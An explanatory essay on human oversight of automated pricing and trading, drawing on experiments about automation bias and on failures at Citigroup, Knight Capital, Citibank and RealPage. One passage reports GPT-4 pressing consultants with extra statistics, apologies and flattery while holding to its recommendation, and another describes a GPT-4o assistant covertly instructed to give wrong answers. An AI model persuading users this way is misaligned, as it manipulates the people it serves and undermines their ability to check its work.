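Zara's experience suggests that feedback can raise adherence if people can interpret it. Letting people adjust the result may help too. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an algorithm when they had some control over its output. A retailer could let managers move a recommended price by up to 5% in either direction, so that a manager with a hunch could act on it without rejecting the whole recommendation. Zara's managers already had much more freedom than this and still often overrode the software, so freedom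 to adjust is not enough by itself.

According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, Alibaba changed the recommended box for orders where it expected packers to overrule the software more than half the time. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The shorter packing time makes this a convincing improvement, because packers can follow recommendations more often without any benefit to the firm.

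In the example of the €100 room, a manager who enters €110 sets the best price but counts as having rejected the recommendation, while one who accepts €112 counts as following it perfectly and sets a slightly worse price. If the hotel pressed its managers to accept more recommendations unchanged, it would get more of the exaggerated prices and perhaps over-reliance too.

A limit on overrides can also make adherence look higher than it is. The hotel manager whose company restricted overrides said he always changed the system's inputs. A count of overridden prices would miss those changes, as it would at the US airline.

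## How analysts come to over-rely on the system

An analyst who checks every price in her first month with new software may find few mistakes, so she checks fewer prices the next month. By the time the software makes a serious error a year later, she may be approving its prices a page at a time.

Most of the evidence on over-reliance comes from recruitment, medicine and reasoning puzzles. Researchers can measure over-reliance only if they know which advice was wrong, and they seldom know this for pricing advice.

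### Why checking declines

Checking less can be reasonable at first. Suppose an analyst starts out expecting one recommendation in ten to be wrong, and updates her estimate as she works:

*estimated error rate = (1 + errors found) ÷ (10 + recommendations checked)*

If she finds no errors in the first 31 recommendations, her estimate falls to 1/41, or 2.4%. In the earlier example, where a review cost €10 and a correction saved €400, even a perfect reviewer should stop checking when the estimated error rate is below 2.5%.

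But the formula counts only the errors she finds, and she will miss some. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted. If 5% of the recommendations she reviews are wrong and she catches 44% of those, she has about an even chance of finding no errors in the first 31. She will then believe the software is wrong half as often as it really is. Once she stops checking, she won't discover her mistake or notice if the software gets worse.

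Errors also become harder to spot as they become rarer. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10% of the correct ratings too. At those rates, an analyst who checks 1,000 recommendations, 300 of them wrong, will object to about 202, and two-thirds of her objections will be justified. If only 10 are wrong, she will object to about 103, and only about four of those objections will be justified. An analyst whose suspicions are nearly always wrong will probably begin to ignore them. The remaining errors may also be subtler, because guardrails and early repairs remove the obvious ones. The experts caught 55% of planted errors when the rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two.

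Accepting a recommendation is usually less work than changing it, as in the hotel software that Garcia and colleagues studied. It takes no work if the system acts without approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Zara's franchise managers also overrode less when they had more prices to set.

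### When better software leads to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this decline in effort and tests the model on professional recruiters. In the model, a reviewer can either put in the effort to check a case, which always gives her the right answer, or follow the AI without checking. She therefore checks only when the AI's chance of being wrong, multiplied by what a right decision is worth to her, is greater than the effort of checking.

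Suppose an analyst minds checking a case 15% as much as she minds making a mistake. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she checks every case and gets them all right. If it is right 90% of the time, she checks nothing and gets 90% right. The better AI leads to worse decisions, but she is better off because the effort she saves matters more to her than the extra mistakes. The firm is worse off if a mistake harms it much more than it harms her.

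In the experiment, 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Dell'Acqua asked them to judge applicants only on mathematical ability, which he knew from test results in an OECD survey of adults. He randomly gave the recruiters either no AI or an AI that was lower-quality, high-quality or perfect, and told them which they had. The lower-quality AI was right 75% of the time, according to Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*.

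Recruiters with the higher-quality AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI, who spent longer on each résumé, were less likely to choose the recommended candidate automatically, and improved with practice. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They could improve on weak advice, but with the higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. A recruiter with a perfect AI can only make mistakes by overriding it, so some of the experienced recruiters' mistakes came from relying on the AI too little.

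The experiment is strong evidence that professionals change how hard they work according to how good they believe the software is. That is not a reason for a firm to buy worse pricing software. A poor room-rate recommendation takes effect whenever the analyst misses it, and no analyst has time to check thousands of rates as closely as the recruiters checked 44 résumés.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments of this kind. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Over-reliance can produce this result, but so can algorithm aversion, because a person who rejects good advice also does worse than the AI alone.

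### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Suppose two hotel analysts each approve a rate of €90 for the night of a big concert. One never looked at that date. The other thought the rate was odd but assumed the software must have information she didn't. The hotel's log records both approvals the same way.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey made a similar distinction between complacency, the tendency to rely on automation, and automation bias, the tendency to adopt its advice without checking it independently. They explained both by how people divide their attention.

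*Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes caused by over-reliance into *errors of commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. An analyst who carefully studies every flagged price can still make errors of omission if she assumes the unflagged prices are sound.

Radiologists have to look at an image to rate it, yet they can still defer to a wrong AI suggestion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Some radiologists may have looked less closely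 because they had a suggestion, so the experiment does not completely separate deference from inattention.

People also defer to other people. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, described in the same paper, all the advice came from humans, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. Lee and Moray found in 1992 that users are more likely to go along with automation when they trust it more than their own judgment, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). A newly hired analyst might therefore approve a price that looks wrong to her, particularly if her colleagues praise the software.

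An analyst who doesn't review the flags may need fewer of them or more time. One who reviews them but defers to the system needs an independent basis for disagreeing, such as a concert calendar, and a manager who won't blame her for every override that turns out badly.

### The right to override

People seem more willing to use an algorithm when they can override it, but they may not watch it any more closely. Firms often cite this ability to override in response to worries about automated pricing.

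Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, studied this with 300 participants in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. In each market, two participants ran competing firms that sold the same product to 60 computerised customers. Each round, they chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The customers would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper firm, splitting evenly if the prices were equal. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120, but if one cut its price to 3, it earned 180 and the other earned nothing. Participants played five games, each with a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

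The pricing algorithm had learned in simulations to keep prices high. It began at 4 and stayed there as long as both firms charged 4. If either firm charged any other price, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4.

One group of 100 participants set all their own prices. A second group could hand an entire game over to the algorithm. In the third group, participants who chose the algorithm saw its recommended price already filled in and could change it in any round.

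| Arrangement | Share who chose the algorithm | Average market price in the last game | Profit per round when both chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 3.1 | – |
| Full delegation | 53% | 2.7 | 120 |
| Recommendations, with the right to override | 82% | 2.2 | 69 |

The percentages are averages over the five games. In individual games they ranged from 45% to 86%, and in both groups fewer people chose the algorithm as the experiment went on.

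With full delegation, about half the markets had one participant who used the algorithm and one who did not. In 35% of these mixed markets, the human player undercut the algorithm, charged 1 in the next round to end the punishment, and then undercut it again. This strategy earns the human player an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from charging 4, but it leaves the algorithm's user with 15. Normann and colleagues believe these players wanted to beat their opponents, even if they earned less themselves. In practice, the algorithm's users earned about 21 per round in these markets, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets, which gave them a good reason to set their own prices next time.

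In the group with recommendations, prices fell because participants kept overriding the algorithm. They followed a recommended price of 4 in 50% to 79% of cases, depending on the game, and a recommended price of 1 in 57% to 68%. If one firm charged less than 4, the algorithm recommended a price of 1 as punishment until both firms charged it, so a firm that charged more than 1 prolonged the punishment. Two participants who followed every recommendation would have earned 120 each per round, but when both had chosen the algorithm, they earned an average of 69 each.

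The right to override clearly made participants more confident about using the algorithm, but not complacent. They overrode it often, setting lower prices that mostly hurt their own results. But these participants set one price at a time and saw the result immediately. An analyst responsible for 5,000 prices has the same right but far less opportunity to use it. An executive may approve the software because analysts can override it, without asking how often they would be able to. The experiment didn't test whether this happens.

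Another market experiment shows how easily a hidden bias in advice can influence people. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) put 129 participants in groups of three competing firms and had them decide how much to produce. For some participants, the researchers secretly lowered the algorithm's recommendations by 8.25 units, the difference between the competitive output of 24.75 units per firm and the output per firm that would maximize the group's combined profit. Those participants produced less and earned more than competition would normally allow.

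The biased advice was profitable, so following it was not over-reliance in the usual sense. But a pricing team that measures its software only by profit would have no reason to look for such a bias, even though it harms customers and could lead to an antitrust case.

### Professionals who review flawed advice

One of the few experiments with businesspeople includes a pricing task. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to review eight analyses of sales data from a fictional television company. The language model Llama 3.1 had produced the analyses, and each contained at least one flaw. To encourage the reviewers to find the flaws, the researchers highlighted a warning that the AI often made mistakes, had the reviewers restate its methods in their own words, and gave the three best a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

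The pricing task asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tested only $1,000, and five of the ten reviewers noticed. In another task, the AI looked for ways to increase sales but considered only spending levels, for advertising and other items, that the company had tried before. Nobody objected, although spending more than before is an obvious option.

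The reviewers were better at spotting a mistaken statement than a missing one. Most didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. Evidently, a reviewer can know about holidays and still not think of them while reading a fluent analysis. This is a bad sign for pricing, where firms count on analysts to think of the concert or trade fair that the software has left out.

Ten people are too few to establish a detection rate. Because all eight analyses were flawed, the experiment also couldn't show how many sound ones the reviewers would have rejected. The reviewers knew they were looking for mistakes, so analysts who rarely see one may well do worse.

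Asking a language model to justify its answers may not keep analysts from over-relying on it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check GPT-4's answers while choosing which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the whole study at 244 consultants. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics in its favour. When they persisted, it added apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion. Walsh does not report how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation, so the study is better evidence of how this pressure works than of how often it succeeds. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

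In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a much larger experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. About a third had no AI, a third had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on its model might lead them to discriminate, but participants in that group were still as likely to follow it as those with the fair model were to follow theirs.

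EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from these results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Pay may explain part of the result, because the professionals' earnings depended on how well the applicants they chose performed or how much they repaid. The discriminatory model also predicted these outcomes more accurately (92% against 85% for loans). A warning about one kind of harm may have little effect on people who are paid for something else. The bankers in this experiment decided who received a loan but did not set the interest rate.

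Expertise seems to help, but not reliably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the result. This suggests that experiments with the general public overstate the problem among professionals. Yet even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

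### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to have analysts write down their own price before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification and then saw advice. When the advice contradicted them, members of the general public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. These rates are low, perhaps because participants had already committed to an answer. The study can't confirm this because it had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

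Committing to a price early can also make people less likely to follow good advice. In Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer's study, salespeople entered their own prices first and seldom moved towards the model's, although its advice was probably profitable. Setting prices twice also takes time. A firm could ask for an independent price on a few flagged products where a missed error would cost much more than the analyst's time.

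According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Virk and Liu cite research in which even incorrect explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations. For a hotel analyst, "a nearby rival has raised its rate to €140" is a useful explanation because she can look up the rival's rate. "Strong demand signals" gives her nothing to check, so it may only make a bad rate look better.

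The format of an explanation also matters. In a second survey, Virk and Liu asked 18 professionals to review analyses that set out each step separately. Eight of the nine who saw the pricing task in this form noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the researchers also listed two alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed. Reviewers shown alternatives found more flaws in some of the other tasks, so the researchers treat the results as early evidence. With groups this small, a couple of unusually careful reviewers could explain much of the difference.

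Showing analysts how uncertain the software is should help them decide where to look. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how good their AI was and worked harder when it was worse, which suggests that people use such information. But if analysts check only the prices that the software marks as doubtful, they will miss more of the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The field experiments at Zalando, the metal retailer and the spare-parts retailers did not vary whether staff saw the software's uncertainty, so they can't show which effect is larger in pricing.

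Some firms might ask analysts to give reasons for their decisions. Reviewers in Virk and Liu's study had to restate what the AI had done and still missed serious flaws, so an analyst who summarises the software's reasoning has not necessarily questioned it. Requiring reasons only for overrides could make over-reliance worse, because it adds work only when analysts disagree with the system. The labelling experiment suggests that even a little extra effort can discourage corrections. A fairer rule would also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances, but no pricing experiment described here has measured the effect of either rule.

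The effect of accountability for results has been measured better, though in experiments with puzzles. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles whose obvious answer was wrong and let them consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. On about half the puzzles, hidden instructions made the assistant give that answer with a short justification.

In the first experiment, participants who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. This figure exaggerates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. People without the assistant got 46% of the questions right, while those who had it got 32% right when it was wrong. Overall, people with access to the assistant were also more confident in their answers, at 77% compared with 65%.

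A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They answered fewer questions correctly, but were not clearly more likely to follow wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some other studies and reduced it in others. Giving analysts more time might therefore improve their own judgment without making them more sceptical of the software.

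In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. Among people who consulted the assistant, the payments and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers that they overrode from 20% to 42%. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

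| Share of questions answered correctly | No assistant | Assistant correct | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Incentives and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Participants with financial incentives and feedback did better in every column. But wrong advice still left them about 19 percentage points below what they managed without the assistant, compared with 12 points for the other group. The two gaps are too uncertain to show that the harm grew, but there is no sign that it shrank. Shaw and Nave introduced the incentives and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

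A pricing firm can copy the payments more easily than the feedback. Zara already tied its managers' pay to revenue, but a manager who accepts a recommended price never gets a message saying the price was wrong. To give analysts feedback as clear as the puzzle-solvers had, a firm would have to include some recommendations that it knows are wrong. Auditors can also use this method to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

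## Whether warnings and second approvals stop errors

Even when an analyst misses a pricing error, another control may stop it. The software can show a warning, a colleague may have to approve the price, or a limit can block it.

Most well-documented failures of these controls come from trading and payments rather than AI pricing, because regulators and courts publish detailed accounts of trading and payment errors. A retailer that lists a £500 sofa for £5 usually just corrects the price, without publishing an account of what went wrong.

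Some lessons from banks apply to pricing. A pricing manager has the same reasons as a trader to click past a long list of warnings, and an approver can defer to a colleague in any line of work. But a hotel can correct a rate within minutes and lose money only on rooms it has already sold, while a bank usually can't take back a trade. Bank controls are also often meant to catch people's mistakes, while a pricing analyst has to catch mistakes made by software.

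The table compares what has to happen for each of four controls to stop an error. A *hard block* is a guardrail that the person at the screen can't dismiss.

| Control | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Someone notices the error without a prompt | Amazon textbook, 2011 |
| Warning | The person who sees it reads it and decides not to continue | Citigroup share sale, 2022 |
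| Second approver | The approver spots what the first person missed | Citibank's Revlon payment, 2020 |
| Hard block | The error is large enough to cross the limit | Citigroup share sale, 2022 |

### Two prices with no ceiling

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91, Eisen writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

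The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each basing their price on the other's. Adweek quotes the pattern Eisen found. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. After each full round,

*new price = old price × 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ old price × 1.268*

Both prices therefore rose about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days. If profnath was asking $1.73 million when the lab first looked, bordeebook's next price would have been about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds would have raised it to $23.7 million. That matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 that The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports for 18 April, when profnath finally noticed.

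Each rule makes some sense by itself. Many sellers slightly undercut a rival, and one with a better reputation might charge 27% more. But prices keep rising if the product of the two multipliers is more than 1, and keep falling if it is less than 1. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1% will cut their prices by about 2% a round. A seller can't discover the problem by checking only its own rule, but a $500 ceiling on either listing would have stopped the rise.

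The error in the textbook's price probably cost little, since few people would pay millions for a book. Prices that are too low can do more harm because customers rush to buy. In December 2014, a fault in repricing software that independent sellers used on Amazon's British site cut the prices of many of their products to one penny for about an hour. Some of the goods shipped before anyone could cancel the orders. A minimum price for each product would have prevented those sales, unless the fault could bypass it too.

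### 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader checked the order's value in only one field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the screen showed the correct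 total.

The order then passed through several more controls:

| Control | Result | Value of orders that could still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single stocks | Cancelled 58 of the 349 orders in the basket | $196bn |
| Box with 711 warnings | The trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed | $196bn |
| Final confirmation showing the total | The trader clicked OK | $196bn |
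| Checks at the start of the trading system | Rejected 7 orders | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders | $24.6bn |

The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, while looking at a separate risk system, and cancelled the order about three minutes later. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

The warning box showed only 18 lines at a time. The trader could cancel the whole basket or dismiss all the lesser warnings with one click, without scrolling down. One of those warnings applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. It could not show the basket's value because market data was missing, and according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), it was at the bottom of the list.

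The length of the list should have been a warning. A correct order of $58 million across 349 stocks would have averaged about $166,000 per stock, and the size warning for a single stock started at $50 million, so the order would probably have set off few, if any, size warnings. But traders were used to the warning box. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader said they often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had also reported that year that managers did not monitor which warnings traders dismissed, so the firm had no good way to tell sensible dismissals from careless ones.

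A shorter warning might not have been enough, because the trader clicked OK on a short final confirmation that gave a total of about $196 billion. People can overlook even an absurd figure if they don't compare it with the one they intended. The software could force that comparison by requiring the trader to type the expected total and blocking the order if the actual total was far from it. A pricing tool could do the same before an analyst publishes a large batch of discounts. This design seems promising, but the Citigroup case can't show how often it would work.

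### Alerts that nobody acted on

Citigroup also had staff whose job was to spot problems during trading. Within six seconds, the trading system generated 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it, which usually monitored clients' orders, did not escalate them. The desk was phoning colleagues and searching the news to find out why share prices were falling across Europe while the alerts were on its own monitoring system.

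A separate monitoring team saw only a small part of the error because its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and waited four hours before following up.

A long list and a strict filter can both hide how large a problem is. A single alert showing that one trader had sent 284 large orders worth $189 billion would have been much harder to overlook. Pricing software could likewise group its flags by cause, so that a faulty cost file affecting 5,000 products produces one urgent alert instead of 5,000 minor ones.

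The order in which staff handle alerts also matters. In May 2018, the same Citigroup firm had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company for a client at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the alert for the purchase, split the order and resent part of it, but they did not see the alert for the sale until after trading closed. Buying without selling pushed up the share price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the monitoring software did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them one after another.

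Knight Capital, an American broker, had a much larger failure on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code in the days before on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to exchanges, but missed the last one. That server still had an old program that no longer tracked how much of an order it had filled, so when 212 customer orders reached it, it kept resending them. Knight made 4 million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million.

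Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error caused by the incomplete installation. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the disaster if its monitoring had included these 97 emails. That may be right, but it is easier to say in hindsight. The order does not report how many similar emails staff received on a normal morning. If they usually received none, 97 should have alarmed anyone who looked, but if they usually received 90, adding the emails to the monitoring screen might only have given them more to ignore.

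Knight's staff also had to recognise the problem themselves once trading began. Senior employees saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show the limit, and exceeding it did not stop the orders. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers repeat orders too.

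### Three approvers and one misunderstanding

Citibank, another part of Citigroup, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. In August 2020 it needed to pay the lenders interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, but direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account at the bank. Unless staff changed the default, the software would send the principal to the lenders.

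The Second Circuit's ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) describes the bank's "six-eye" procedure, in which one person entered a payment, a second checked it and a senior manager gave final approval. In this case all three approved the payment, and the bank sent out the principal three years early. Citibank discovered the mistake the next day.

Judge Jesse Furman explained in his earlier trial ruling why the extra checks didn't help. All three people believed that entering the internal account in one field would keep the principal in the bank, but the software required it in three. The software also warned that money was about to leave the bank, but didn't give the amount. The same warning would have appeared for a correct payment, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

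Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Judge Furman ruled that they could keep it, but the appeals court overturned his judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. By then Citibank had spent two years in litigation. Three people had approved the payment under the same misunderstanding, so adding a fourth approver who shared it would not have stopped the error.

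### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two analysts review the same prices, and each catches 70% of the errors. Together they catch

*1 − (share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses)*

If two analysts each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, the second misses 30% of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss 9% and catch 91%. But an error that is hard for one analyst to see is often hard for the other, especially if they have had the same training and are looking at the same screen.

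| Share of the first analyst's misses that the second also misses | Errors caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 91% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 100% | 70% |

In every row, each analyst catches 70% of errors when working alone. A firm that tests its analysts one at a time could therefore believe that two of them together catch 91% of errors when they actually catch 73%.

Reviewers may also take less care because they rely on each other. The first assumes that the second will catch any mistakes, and the second assumes that the first has already removed them. If this lowers each person's detection rate from 70% to 45%, together they catch just under 70% of errors even if their misses are independent, which is no better than one careful reviewer working alone.

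A second reviewer also creates more false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound prices, and either objection is enough to block a price, the firm blocks 19% of its sound prices.

A firm can make the two checks more independent by giving the second reviewer different information and hiding the first reviewer's verdict. If both reviewers use a demand forecast that is missing half the bookings, it will mislead them both. The second reviewer could look at competitors' rates or the supplier's invoice instead. Zalando approves prices in batches, which provides little second check on the price of any one item.

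Another independent check is to compare what goes into a process with what comes out. Revlon had just sent Citibank the money for the interest, so someone could have compared that amount with the total about to leave the bank. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. A retailer could compare the prices on its website with the list its analysts approved. These checks don't require the reviewer to understand the software or judge whether a price is good.

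The SEC also believed that a second technician could have noticed the server Knight had missed. This seems plausible, because checking whether all eight servers have the new code is simple and gives a definite answer. An approver who has to decide whether €140 is the right price for a room has a much harder task and is more likely to defer to the analyst.

The bank cases can't show how often warnings and second approvals work, because regulators investigated errors that got through, and errors that a warning or an approver stopped rarely leave a public record. The pricing experiments at Zalando, the metal retailer and the spare-parts retailers can't show this either, because they did not vary the number of approvers or the design of warnings.

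### Blocks that nobody can click past

The hard blocks at Citigroup stopped $248 billion of the mistaken order even though the trader paid no attention to them. A limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the rest. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion. Citigroup added the same limit in London 11 days after the incident and reduced its limit on a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

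A limit can also become too loose over time. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by more than 5% after the order arrived. The firm raised this to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident more than two years later. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. A hotel could make the same mistake by raising its maximum rate for a festival and forgetting to lower it afterwards.

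A hard block also protects a firm only if staff can't easily change the limit. Citigroup limited the size of each price quote that an automated system gave clients for certain derivatives. Traders needed a committee's approval to change the limit, but between January 2020 and February 2021 they made about 985 changes without it, including 31 increases, because they didn't know approval was required. This is one of the closest parallels to a pricing team, where the analyst who wants an unusual price may also be able to edit the limit that blocks it.

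Controls can also stop working without anyone noticing, and one fault can disable several that seem separate. In January 2021, Citigroup turned off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug turned off several other controls with it, including a block and an alert to monitoring staff. That May, one client order generated more than a million smaller orders, at about 600 a second. The monitoring staff received no alert, and an outside exchange spotted the problem first.

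Hard blocks also stop some good decisions. Let *q* be the share of prices beyond a limit that are wrong, *m* the share of those errors that a reviewer would let through after a warning, *L* the loss from each one, and *D* the cost of blocking a sound price. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, a block is better than a warning when

*q·m·L > (1 − q)·D*

Suppose reviewers let 30% of errors through despite a warning, each of those errors costs €400, and blocking a sound price costs €30. Blocking prices beyond the limit is then better than issuing a warning if more than 20% of them are wrong. A warning is probably enough for a room rate that rises by 15%, because many such increases are sound. A rate that falls to a tenth of its usual level is nearly always a mistake, so the software should block it until someone other than the analyst approves an exception.

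Knight had a smaller failure in its own pricing ten months before its order router sent the mistaken orders that led to its collapse. After a weekend disaster-recovery exercise in October 2011, one of its desks kept using the test data on Monday morning to produce automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by making that system stop quoting after each trade, restricting it to market hours and adding a check of the test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

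## How firms lose control of automated pricing

A pricing team is more likely to lose control over several years, through small changes that each seem reasonable at the time, than in 45 minutes, as Knight Capital did with its trading. For example, a hotel might turn on auto-accept for quiet weekdays and later for every date, a retailer might ask analysts to justify their overrides, or a firm might not replace an experienced analyst who leaves.

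The table lists five ways this can happen, with a sign of each that a firm could look for.

| How the firm loses control | What changes | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance becomes the default | Prices take effect unless someone objects, and fewer people look at them | Nobody remembers who chose the auto-accept limits, or when |
| Overriding becomes costly or forbidden | Accepting takes one click, while rejecting takes a written reason or an argument | Analysts alter forecasts to get the price they want |
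| Staff lose the skill to judge prices | Analysts have only ever reviewed the software's prices | In an outage, analysts leave yesterday's prices in place because they have no view of their own |
| Decisions outrun review | The system makes commitments faster than anyone can check them | Analysts review prices that customers have already paid |
| Nobody can stop the system in time | The people who notice a fault can't halt the updates | Staff disagree about who may switch the system off |

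These signs are not proof, because they can have other causes. For example, analysts at the US airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied inflated forecasts because the optimiser set prices too low, not because anyone had banned overrides.

### Auto-accept and guardrails at RealPage

RealPage is the largest US provider of rent-setting software for ordinary apartment buildings. The U.S. Department of Justice and a group of states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend rents to competing landlords.

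The court documents in this antitrust case describe in unusual detail how a vendor can influence the way its customers review recommendations, though a landlord who was happy to charge higher rents had not necessarily lost control.

When it announced the lawsuit, the government alleged that RealPage used auto-accept, along with its pricing advisers, to encourage loyalty to the algorithm's recommendations.

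Auto-accept limits are supposed to reflect a landlord's own view of which price changes need a person's attention. The government alleged that Greystar, one of the largest US landlords, gave its standard auto-accept settings to a competitor, Willow Bridge, after Willow Bridge's director of revenue management asked for them, according to Multifamily Dive. A landlord that copies such settings has limits on its software but has not decided for itself where they should be.

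The software's guardrails also allegedly favoured higher rents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's later settlement with RealPage, the software calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data. It allegedly never recommended a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling.

Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling is $2,200. If demand jumps and the model's best estimate is $2,300, the software can recommend $2,300. If demand collapses and the best estimate is $1,700, the software recommends $1,800, and auto-accept may apply that rent without anyone's approval.

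A limit on daily changes can have the same bias. If rents may rise by 5% a day but fall by only 2%, a rent can go from $2,000 to $2,100 overnight and then take three days to fall back.

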